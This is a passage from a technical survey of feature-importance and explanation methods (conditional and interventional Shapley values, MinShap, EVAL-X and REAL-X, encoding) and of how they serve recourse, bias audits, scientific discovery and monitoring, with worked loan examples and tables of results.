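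income: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

savings: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

These are also the features' Shapley shares of the variance. The two methods can differ when there are more features or the relationships are nonlinear. Du and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed features, DFI divides the explained variance in the same way Genizi proposed in 1993.

In one of their simulations, the outcome was five times the first of ten features plus noise, and the second feature had a correlation of 0.8 with the first. In theory, of the signal's variance of 25, LOCO gives the first feature only 25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 9, while DFI gives it 17 and the second feature 8. In the estimates, LOCO also gave the first feature a reduced score, while DFI gave it at least 16.

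A positive DFI score doesn't always mean that a feature improves predictions. In another simulation, the outcome was again five times the first feature plus noise, but the second feature was now three times the square of the first, plus noise of its own. The second feature therefore reflects the first feature's distance from zero but not its sign. Under squared error, it doesn't help predict the outcome, either alone or with the first feature, but it still received a positive DFI score. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this case doesn't fit their method's assumptions.

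The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. Du and colleagues give an example in which two exact duplicates each receive the whole variance. Under the conversion used for the loan example, each one's share instead approaches half as their correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues recommend reporting the choice and testing whether the ranking holds under other settings. The theory also covers only squared error, and the conversion is hard to estimate when there are many features and few cases.

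They applied DFI to 611 samples of HIV to study which features predict resistance to an antibody called VRC01. The 832 features fell into 14 groups, many of them correlated. DFI gave the highest scores to sites that vary together with the antibody's binding site, features that affect sugar molecules near it, and the binding site itself. An earlier analysis of the same data, using a different method, had also identified binding and sugar features as important. This agreement is reassuring, but it can't show whether DFI divided importance correctly among the groups.

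### Finding features that add nothing

Choosing features calls for the opposite treatment of redundancy. A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing to the others, and Sarpong and Commey warn against treating such values as a guide to which features to keep. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average in the Shapley formula with a minimum:

MinShap_i = min over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

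A feature scores above zero only if it improves the prediction no matter which other features are already known. In the loan example, the minimum improvement from income is 0.09, which occurs when savings is already known. The minimum improvement from savings is 0, so the method drops it.

Zheng and Raskutti give an example with a chain of causes, X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, where each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. X1 and each noise term have variance 1.

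| Feature | Added alone | Shapley value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

All three features predict Y, but X1 and X2 add nothing to the prediction once X3 is known. Raising X1 would still raise Y, through X2 and X3, so a feature with a minimum of zero can have influence in the world.

MinShap relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full set of other features, which is also when its LOCO score is zero. With perfect predictors and unlimited data, MinShap and LOCO therefore select the same features, so any advantage of MinShap comes from how well it works with limited data.

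To test this, Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of outcome, each with 20 features and 3,000 cases, and repeated each simulation 100 times. For each pair of runs, they measured stability as the number of features selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one.

| Outcome | MinShap | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear, with interactions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
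| Interactions that depend on another feature | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 |

LOCO tended to select too many irrelevant features. Repeating it on many random halves of the data and keeping only the features it selected most often raised its stability to between 0.93 and 1.00 for three of the outcomes. For the nonlinear outcome, its stability was 0.72. MinShap did about as well as this improved version and took much less time.

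Null monotonicity fails for the staircase light. Each switch adds no information on its own but adds 1 bit when the other is known, so both minimums are zero and MinShap drops both switches, while LOCO keeps them. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. They also assume that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. The diabetes test violates that assumption, because the disease raises glucose. Carbohydrates alone don't help predict the disease, so MinShap would drop them, although they improve a prediction made from glucose.

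MinShap can wrongly drop suppressors even when both assumptions hold. Suppose repayment depends only on salary, and total income consists of salary, gifts and small sums from elsewhere. Gifts are independent of salary, so they don't predict repayment by themselves. But they are useful alongside total income, because subtracting them gives a better estimate of salary. If the inputs also include salary, MinShap is right to drop gifts, which add nothing once salary is known. If the only inputs are total income and gifts, MinShap still drops gifts, and the predictions get worse.

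## Errors in estimating predictive relevance

The predictive relevance of savings was easy to compute because the loan example has only two features and known frequencies. Analysts usually have more features and only a sample of inputs. They therefore have to estimate the conditional expectations, and errors in those estimates change the scores.

### A prediction for every subset

Conditional Shapley values compare the best predictions from different subsets of features. With d features there are 2^d subsets, and each one except the empty set and the full set needs its own conditional distribution. That means estimating 254 distributions for eight features, 16,382 for fourteen and more than a billion for thirty. With many features, analysts can use a random sample of subsets, but they still need an estimate for each sampled subset.

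*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to estimate a model's expected output when only some features are known. An analyst can draw plausible values for the missing features, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. The analyst can also train a new model to predict the original model's output from the known features, since the best prediction under squared error is the conditional expectation.

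The simplest way to draw plausible values is to take them from rows that match on the known features. This works for the loan data, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a thousand applications average less than one row per combination. Continuous features hardly ever match exactly. Analysts therefore accept similar rows and give the closest ones the most weight. Accepting only close matches leaves few rows and makes the estimate noisy, while accepting distant ones weakens the link between the known features and the drawn values. Once every row counts as similar, the result is the marginal expectation.

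Loose matching can therefore make a proxy look less predictive than it is. For example, if it gives an estimated approval rate of 0.7 for applicants with high savings, when the true rate is 0.9, the conditional Shapley value of savings falls from 0.2 to 0.1 for the applicant with high income and high savings. This is halfway to the interventional value of 0.

Another solution is to assume that the features jointly follow bell curves. The analyst then needs only their means, variances and correlations. If feature 1 has the value x1, feature 2 follows a bell curve with

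mean = μ_2 + ρ (σ_2/σ_1)(x1 − μ_1)

variance = σ_2² (1 − ρ²)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Similar formulas cover any number of known features. The method needs little data, but its assumption can be badly wrong. If x2 is the square of x1, and x1 is as often negative as positive, the correlation can be zero. The method then treats the features as independent, although x1 completely determines x2.

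A Gaussian copula relaxes part of the assumption by letting each feature have any distribution. It uses the ranks of each feature's values to convert them to a normal distribution, draws the missing features on that scale and converts them back. It still assumes that the converted features are jointly normal, so it would also miss the squared feature. Neither method can handle categories such as occupation unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

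Generative models estimate from the data how features depend on each other. One method fits a decision tree for each subset of known features. The tree groups the rows by those features, and the method draws the missing values from the matching group. Another method, VAEAC, trains a neural network to fill in randomly hidden features, so the same network works for every subset. These methods make weaker assumptions but take longer to train.

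Drawing values also requires many runs of the original model. To explain 250 predictions with eight features and 250 draws per subset, Olsen and colleagues had to run it 15,875,000 times. Training a separate predictor for each subset requires only one run per training row, or 1,000 here, because every predictor can learn from the same recorded outputs. However, this method requires training 254 predictors, and each captures only the information that its family of models can use.

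### One model trained on masked inputs

A single surrogate model can replace all the separate predictors. During training, a random subset R of the features stays visible and a mask hides the others. The surrogate g receives the visible values and a record of which features are visible, and training minimises

E_X E_R [(f(X) − g(X_R, R))²]

The mask must be independent of the input. The objective is then a weighted sum with one term for each subset:

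Σ_S P(R = S) × E[(f(X) − g(X_S, S))²]

Since g knows which features are visible, a flexible enough g can choose its predictions for each subset separately. It minimises the sum by minimising every term, and the minimum of each term is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. With log loss, the optimum is instead the true probability of each output given the visible features, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?*

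Masks often replace hidden values with zeros, so without the record of visible features, the surrogate can't distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. If the mask hides the income of an applicant with high savings, the surrogate receives a zero for income and a one for savings, and it should predict 0.9. If the applicant is known to have low income and high savings, the surrogate receives the same two numbers but should predict 0.

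Training on every possible mask quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. A thousand rows become 254,000 with eight features and more than 65 million with sixteen. Neural networks can instead learn from a new random mask at each step. The optimum is the same, but one network has to learn thousands of prediction problems and may learn some of them badly.

### How accurate the estimates are

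Olsen and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with eight features, for which they could compute the true Shapley values. When the features were Gaussian, methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution were usually the most accurate. With skewed data, a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution did best and the Gaussian method got worse. The marginal expectation was accurate for independent features but often the least accurate for strongly correlated ones. It did relatively better with only 100 training rows, because the other methods had little data from which to learn the correlations.

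For real data, nobody knows the true values. Olsen and colleagues therefore measured how far each estimate v̂ was from the model's full output. On average over the inputs,

E[(f(X) − v̂)²] = E[(v − v̂)²] + E[(f(X) − v)²]

where v is the true conditional expectation. The last term is the same for every method, so a lower score means a better estimate. In the loan example, the average score over the two single features is 0.045 for a perfect estimate and 0.125 for the marginal expectation. In real data the lowest possible score is unknown, so the scores rank the methods without showing how close the best one is to the truth.

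Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, repeated the comparison with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, which makes a separate predictor for each subset much cheaper. The scores below come from both papers, and lower is better:

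| Method | Abalone age | Diabetes | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal expectation | 8.67 | 0.203 | 0.145 |
| Similar rows | 1.54 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Bell curves | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| VAEAC | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| One masked neural network | 1.17 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| Separate TabPFN predictions | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 |

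The marginal expectation did worst by far on the abalone data, where the average correlation between features is 0.89. No method did best on every dataset, but random forests did best on the wine data, where the model being explained was also a random forest. Olsen and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor that resembles the original model, because a smooth predictor does not easily reproduce the sudden jumps in a forest's output.

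Small gains in accuracy can require much more computing time. On census data with fourteen features, separate models made of boosted decision trees had the best (lowest) score, 0.026, but took 35 days of processor time. VAEAC scored 0.027 in five and a half days. TabPFN scored 0.029 in under eleven hours, though it ran on a graphics processor, so the times aren't directly comparable.

TabPFN did much worse as a single surrogate. Olsen and Christensen gave it complete rows as examples, then marked whole columns as missing in the rows to be predicted, and its abalone score rose from 1.14 to 5.07. They suspect the tables TabPFN was trained on rarely had entire columns missing. Adding examples with missing columns reduced the score to 1.19.

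These scores measure errors in the value function, and errors for different subsets of features can cancel out in a Shapley value. In the simulations, however, methods with better scores also tended to have more accurate Shapley values.

### Shuffling correlated features

Permutation importance doesn't require estimating conditional distributions, but shuffling a column creates combinations of feature values that are rare or absent in the data. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that the score then depends on the model's predictions where it had little or no training data.

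Suppose income and savings are both high or both low in 99% of a bank's applications. Among 1,000 applications, shuffling the savings column raises the number with one high and the other low from 10 to about 500. Half of the test therefore depends on how the model treats combinations that made up 1% of its training data.

Suppose one model approves every applicant with high income, and a second approves only those who also have high savings. The models disagree about 5 of the 1,000 real applications. Shuffling savings changes none of the first model's decisions but about 250 of the second's. This correctly measures the second model's sensitivity to savings, but it is misleading as a measure of predictive relevance, because someone predicting that model's decisions from income alone would be wrong about only 5 of the 1,000 applications.

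For a linear model, Hooker and colleagues prove that the expected permutation score, measured by squared error on the training data, is

2β_i² × Σ (x_i − μ_i)²

where the sum runs over the rows. The correlation between features doesn't appear in the formula, because a linear model continues along the same straight line outside the data. A forest or a neural network may do almost anything there.

The subtitle of their paper says that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model could be retrained without the feature, as in LOCO, or could describe how the features depend on one another. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives. One measures the model's reliance on a feature conditional on the others. Another replaces the feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that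 keeps its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. The third restricts plots of a feature's effect to small changes near real data. The paper's results show that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. However, conditional replacements and knockoffs require an estimate of how the features are related, and a poor estimate can again produce unrealistic inputs.

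### Predictions hidden in the choice of features

Some explanations consist of a few features that a program selects for each input. A predictor trained on the selected features can predict the output accurately even when those features are useless, so its accuracy is not a reliable test of the explanation.

Suppose a model returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, and two of its features, A and B, are coin tosses unrelated to the output. A selector shows only A when the output is 1 and only B when it is 0. A predictor trained on these selections will always be right, because it can use which feature is visible and ignore the feature's value. Such an explanation is called encoding, because the selection itself reveals the output.

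L2X allows this because it trains its selector and predictor together. Its lower bound on the information that the selected features carry about the output holds for a fixed set of features S, but the selector receives the whole input before it chooses S. The predictor can therefore learn the probability of the output given both the values of the features in S and the fact that the selector chose S, so its loss can be lower than those values alone would allow. Training on random masks avoids the problem because the masks are independent of the input.

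Choosing one pixel from an image with 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method with a penalty for each selected feature will select at most one feature at its optimum.

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a bank judges employed applicants by income and retired applicants by savings. The selector can show income for employed applicants and savings for retired ones, and the predictor can infer employment status from which field is visible. The explanation then omits employment status, although the bank's decision depends on it.

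Jethani and colleagues introduced EVAL-X to detect such explanations. It trains a separate predictor on randomly masked inputs, in which each feature is shown with probability ½, and uses that predictor to evaluate the selections. In the coin-toss example, A appears equally often with both outputs in the training data, so the predictor returns ½ and is right 50% of the time.

REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. It trains a predictor q on random masks and a selector that maximises

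E[log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|]

where y is the target, |S| is the number of selected features and λ is the penalty for each one. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two can't develop a code.

The researchers tested these methods on images of handwritten digits. They also built BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training, to check that any improvement came from separating the two models. The table shows how often the selected pixels led to the right digit:

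| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected one pixel per image, so its 96% accuracy came from the position of that pixel. Under EVAL-X its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing among ten digits. The 11.4% is uncertain because the training masks show each pixel with probability ½, which leaves about 392 of the 784 visible, so the predictor is practically never trained on one pixel alone. Drawing the number of visible pixels first would train it on more small subsets. The conclusion that position explains L2X's accuracy doesn't depend on the exact EVAL-X figure, since the brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit 96% of the time.

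On three artificial datasets, one feature determined which group of other features affected the outcome. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. With eleven features, the researchers could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained models, one for each subset of features. Their scores differed by at most 0.027 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

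Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. They judged whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. This supports the EVAL-X results, though the model may not use the regions that a radiologist finds useful.

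### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding for explanations in general. Let e(x) be the set of features that an explanation selects for input x. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(y | x_S, e(x) = S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

An explanation encodes if someone who already knows the selected values can learn more about the target from the fact that the explanation selected those features. If it doesn't encode, a reader learns about the target only from the values themselves. An explanation that always shows the same features never encodes, because its choice of features gives no information about the input.

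By this definition, even a sensible explanation can encode. Suppose the bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, and the two features are independent and each high for half of applicants. An explanation shows income if it is high, savings if only savings are high, and income if both are low. For a rejected applicant, it therefore shows "low income". Half of all applicants with low income are approved, but none of those whose explanation shows low income are, because the explanation would have shown savings if their savings were high. The reader can infer that savings are low only by knowing how the selector works.

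Puli and colleagues use a similar example to test evaluation methods. The features a, b and c are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. If c is 1, the target y equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Given only that a is 1, the probability that y is 1 is 0.9 × ½ + 0.5 × ½ = 0.7. Given also that the explanation selected a, the probability is 0.9, so the selection encodes information about y beyond the value of a.

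They say an evaluation weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score, and strongly detects it if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does.

Two existing evaluations, ROAR and FRESH, fail even the weak test. As Puli and colleagues describe them, both remove the selected features, train a new predictor on the rest, and give the best score when that predictor does no better than guessing. In the example, removing a when c is 1 leaves b and c, which carry no information about y, so the encoding explanation gets the best score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another fault in ROAR. Processing an explanation in ways that add no information about the model, such as blurring it, can often improve its score.

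EVAL-X passes the weak test but not the strong one. Its predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to the value of y that matches the visible feature, and this value is right 90% of the time, so the encoding explanation has an average log loss of

−0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.64 bits

Always showing c has a loss of 1 bit, and always showing a has a loss of 0.88 bits. Neither explanation encodes, yet both score worse. When all three features may be shown, showing them all scores best and doesn't encode. The problem arises when the explanation has to be short, and people usually want short explanations.

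To measure encoding directly, Puli and colleagues calculate how many bits the selection adds to the values:

E[I(y; E_S | X_S = x_S)]

Here E_S is 1 if the explanation selects S and 0 otherwise, and the average is over the explanations that occur. The result is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. It is 0.15 bits in the three-coin example and 1 bit in the example with the noise features A and B. Puli and colleagues also developed a score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it strongly detects encoding. Applying it to real data still requires estimating these conditional probabilities, which involves all the difficulties described above.

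### Explanations that favour one answer

An explanation can also mislead by showing only the features that support one answer. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient might have a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but if the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

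SHAP and LIME can have this problem because they score features for a particular class, and a reader may look only at the highest scores. If a method scores features for the true class, the selected features can predict that class better on average than the whole input does. Scoring features for the model's predicted class prevents this, but can still make the prediction look too certain for some inputs. The paper recommends selecting features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values given the full input.

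### Text explanations

Some text models select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone, so the selected words seem to be a faithful explanation by design. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg objected that readers assume the selected words are the evidence for the decision, when the selector may already have made the decision and chosen words that signal it to the classifier. They proposed that a model should first classify the whole text, then select words, and then check that those words lead to the same decision. The check is convincing only if the classifier hasn't learned to use signals from the selector.

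An independent classifier can still give a high score to words the model didn't use. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that selects words statistically associated with a model's prediction for a film review. EVAL-X didn't flag these selections as encoding. Its accuracy on selections of 10 to 100 words stayed within 10% of the ordinary accuracy of 92.5%, and matched it on the longer selections. An evaluation based on the words' values scores them highly because they do tend to predict the sentiment, whether or not the model used them.

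Puli and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explanation method can use "not great" to determine that the review is negative, but then select "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day but is more common in negative reviews. They also asked a language model to explain the sentiment of film reviews without encoding. Using STRIPE-X, they found that its explanations still encoded the answer.

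## Which notion serves recourse, bias audits, science and monitoring

An accurate score can still be the wrong one for a task. A rejected applicant wants to change a decision, an auditor wants to know whether a model treats groups differently, a scientist wants to learn about the world, and whoever runs a model wants to notice when it stops working. Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between interventional and conditional Shapley values according to purpose, and tried both on lending, mortality and genetic data.

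### Recourse

Recourse means telling someone who has received an unfavourable decision what they could change to get a better one. To test how well the two kinds of Shapley value support this, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower will default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value in the data, recording the predicted log-odds of default after each replacement. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

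For a model like this one, the result follows almost entirely from algebra. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so replacing feature i with its average lowers them by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's interventional Shapley value. Replacing features in order from the highest value to the lowest therefore reduces the log-odds as much as possible at every step.

Suppose the log-odds are 2x1 + 0.5x3, where x1 is missed payments and x3 is the size of the loan. The model ignores x2, the number of credit enquiries, which has a correlation of 0.8 with missed payments. Each feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and loan size is independent of the other two. An applicant with a value of 1 on all three gets these scores:

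| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.2 |
| Credit enquiries | 0 | 0.8 |
| Loan size | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing the first two features in the interventional order lowers the log-odds by 2.5. Replacing the first two in the conditional order lowers them by only 2, because the model doesn't use the second feature.

The LendingClub test scores explanations by altering features, so it favours sensitivity. A test of prediction could favour the conditional ranking, because someone guessing these log-odds without seeing missed payments could explain 60% of their variance from credit enquiries and only 6% from loan size. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, test prediction and sensitivity separately. They train a second model to stand in for a person who sees an input and its explanation. In one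 task it predicts the original model's output, and in the other it predicts whether that output would rise if a certain feature increased.

Some of the changes in the LendingClub test are also useless as advice. The data include age, for example, and applicants can't change their age to the average. For a nonlinear model, an interventional score may not show whether a small increase in a feature would help or hurt.

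### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Even a change that someone can make may improve the prediction without improving the outcome being predicted. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a model that predicts whether hospital visitors have Covid, so that the hospital can admit only those at low risk. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor with a cough, but it doesn't treat the infection.

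Standard counterfactual explanations can recommend the cough drops because they look only for a different prediction. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, x describes the person before the action, and γ is the probability of success that the person wants. Only actions on causes of the outcome can help, so the method might recommend vaccination but never cough drops. It needs to know the causal structure, which no score computed from the model alone can supply.

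The hospital could instead make its model rely less on symptoms, but the model would probably become less accurate because symptoms are good predictors. König and colleagues also don't regard all gaming as wrong, since a model may be doing something morally questionable. They also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Sensitivity is the right notion for contesting, because a person who thinks a decision was unjust needs to know which features the model responded to, whether or not they could change them.

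Advice that improves only the prediction can also stop working. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. If many people do this, the scores become less accurate, the lender retrains its model, and the advice goes out of date.

They study linear models and assume that the cost of a change grows with its square. The best action for an applicant is then

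a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

Here w contains the model's weights, C the costs of changing features, and G the effects of changing one feature on the others, while κ is larger when changes cost less overall. In the simplest case, the features don't affect one another, each costs the same to change, and κ is 2. Applicants then change each feature by its weight. If income and credit cards both have a weight of 1, each applicant's score rises by 2. But if only income affects repayment, and by the same amount as it affects the score, their prospects of repaying rise by 1.

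Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one the lender would get again by retraining on the applicants' responses to it. They prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model if applicants respond weakly enough and some technical conditions hold. In their experiments on credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to game the model.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) finds that the effects of applicants' own actions can invalidate a recommendation, so they may follow it and still not get the promised decision. It advises lenders not to rely on standard counterfactual explanations, or on causal recourse that aims only at acceptance. Recourse that aims at real improvement can remain valid under a broad range of conditions.

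### Bias audits

A model can treat groups differently even if group membership is not one of its inputs. In Chen and colleagues' mortality model, body mass index received conditional credit although the model used only related features, such as waist circumference.

Now replace body mass index with race, and waist circumference with postcode. The model has no race field to edit, but its predictions may still differ between races. Conditional values can reveal this, and Chen and colleagues suggest using them to look for a model's implicit dependence on an excluded feature. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find such links too. (Auditors would call the postcode a proxy for race. In the loan example "proxy" meant the feature that the model ignores, which here is race.)

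The opposing view is that a conditional score may reflect a correlation in the population rather than a fault in the model. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model's output can correlate with gender because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education. "Correcting" the model could then make it less useful.

Suppose the bank's applicants belong to two groups of equal size, and membership of the first group goes with high income in 90% of applications. The bank's model reads only income, so it approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Group membership then carries as much information about the decision as savings did:

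I(f; group) = 0.531 bits

I(f; group | income) = 0 bits

People can disagree about which number matters, and no measure of importance can settle that disagreement. The first number matters to those who think the bank should not pass on an existing inequality, and the second to those who think income is a fair basis for lending.

The second number also depends on what the auditor conditions on. If the model used postcode instead of income, group membership would add no information about the output once the postcode was known, so an audit that conditioned on postcode would find nothing. An auditor therefore has to condition only on features that are listed as legitimate grounds for a decision. Ferrara proposes a test of this kind for rankings. It checks whether any association with the protected attribute remains after accounting for the relevant features, and it doesn't require access to the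 scoring function.

Ferrara also proposes a test for biases that cancel out. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so approval rates look equal. The test trains a classifier to guess each person's group from the Shapley values of their prediction, and a success rate above chance counts as evidence of unequal treatment. But the original objection applies here too. If women in the data have more education on average, and the model rewards education, the Shapley values for education will help the classifier guess a person's gender.

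Other auditors measure sensitivity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that sets the features linked to protected groups to the values of the most favoured group and measures how far the score moves. According to the paper, an audit should report exactly zero for a decision that uses no such feature. But the method explains the score with a linear surrogate, which can give weight to features the real system never uses. Running the edits on the real system would avoid that problem.

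Correlated features make the results of such audits hard to reproduce. *The Attribution Impossibility* applies its result to a regulator who uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on a protected group's proxy. If the proxy is strongly correlated with an innocent feature and about equally important, an audit of one model has a close to ½ chance of flagging the proxy. With five such proxies, the chance of flagging them all would be about 3%. The paper recommends training many models and auditing them together.

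Auditing many models shows what the bank's training procedure tends to produce. A rejected applicant may instead want to know about the one model that made the decision, and an audit of that model alone can describe it correctly.

### Models that hide their bias

An audit based on altered inputs can also fail because someone has designed the model to pass it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), by Slack and colleagues, shows that a developer can build a racist classifier for which LIME and SHAP return innocuous explanations. The classifier is biased on real inputs but behaves harmlessly on the unrealistic ones that these methods create, so an auditor who uses them mostly sees the harmless behaviour.

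The conditional expectation protects against this because it depends only on outputs for realistic inputs. Frye and colleagues made this argument with their census models, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turned it into a bound. Suppose two models differ by at most ε on realistic inputs, and all their outputs lie between −B and B. If a share Q of the altered inputs is realistic, the models' average outputs with some features removed differ by at most

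εQ + 2B(1 − Q)

With the conditional expectation, Q is 1, so the difference is at most ε. If Q is 0, the bound is 2B, which allows any difference.

This protection is weak when models disagree strongly about even a few people, because the bound uses the largest difference between the models on any realistic input. The bound also assumes that the auditor knows the conditional expectations exactly. Lin and colleagues show that conditional scores may be less stable in another way, because two similar people can get quite different scores if the features are strongly correlated.

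Conditional scores may also attribute a model's output to the wrong feature. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) repeated the attack on two datasets, one with records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifiers used only race on realistic inputs, but on other inputs they used two invented columns that the researchers had correlated with race. Both interventional and conditional values ranked an invented column first for more people than race. The interventional values did so because they reflected the classifiers' behavior on unrealistic inputs, and the conditional values did so because the invented columns were correlated with race.

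Their own method, ManifoldShap, edits features but counts only the results that fall in a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

The method ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented column first. But the test favoured the method by giving it the same region that the researchers had used to decide where the disguise would begin, whereas an auditor would have to guess that boundary.

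The choice of region also determines how much credit a proxy gets. For the loan applicant with high income and high savings, ManifoldShap gives income 0.5 and savings 0 if Z contains all four combinations of the two features. If Z contains only applications in which income and savings match, setting savings to "high" leaves only applicants with high income, so each feature gets 0.25. In a simulation where two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the output depended on only one of them, Taufiq and colleagues found ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4% of cases, compared with more than 30% for conditional values.

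### Science

A biologist who uses a model to search for genes that affect a drug's success wants to learn about the patients' cells, not the model. To test which scores help with this search, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated each patient's drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. In a random ranking, about four of every hundred genes would be among these 40.

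They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Both kinds of Shapley value did better than a random ranking, but the conditional ones recovered more of the true genes at each position in the list. This is because Lasso tends to pick one gene from a group whose activity rises and falls together. If it picks the wrong one, the true gene's coefficient and interventional score are both zero. The true gene still predicts the model's output, so its conditional score isn't zero.

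Changing the model can have the same effect as changing the score. An elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. Suppose two genes always have the same activity, and their coefficients must add up to 2. Lasso penalizes (2, 0) and (1, 1) equally, because the absolute values add up to 2 either way. The squares add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so an elastic net divides the weight equally and both genes get interventional credit.

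Interventional values recovered more true genes from an elastic net than from Lasso. Chen and colleagues judged using an elastic net with interventional values about as effective as using Lasso with conditional values. Fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

Neither solution shows that a high-scoring gene is a cause. Spreading credit over a correlated group gives some to the causal genes and some to genes that are only correlated with them. Spreading credit this way is useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, which is the use Chen and colleagues intend.

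The simulation was also simpler than real biology. Only the 40 genes and noise affected the simulated response, and the response didn't affect any gene. In real patients, the stage of the disease could change both a gene's activity and the response to the drug. The gene would then predict the response, but switching it off might not change the response. A model may also use a suppressor, a feature that improves prediction despite having no association with the response. Telling these cases apart takes experiments or prior knowledge of the causes.

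### Monitoring

Because predictive relevance depends on the input distribution, it can change while the bank's model stays the same. The table shows how much information savings carries if half of applicants still have high income and half have high savings, but the two features agree less often than before:

| Applications in which income and savings agree | Information from savings about the decision |
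|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

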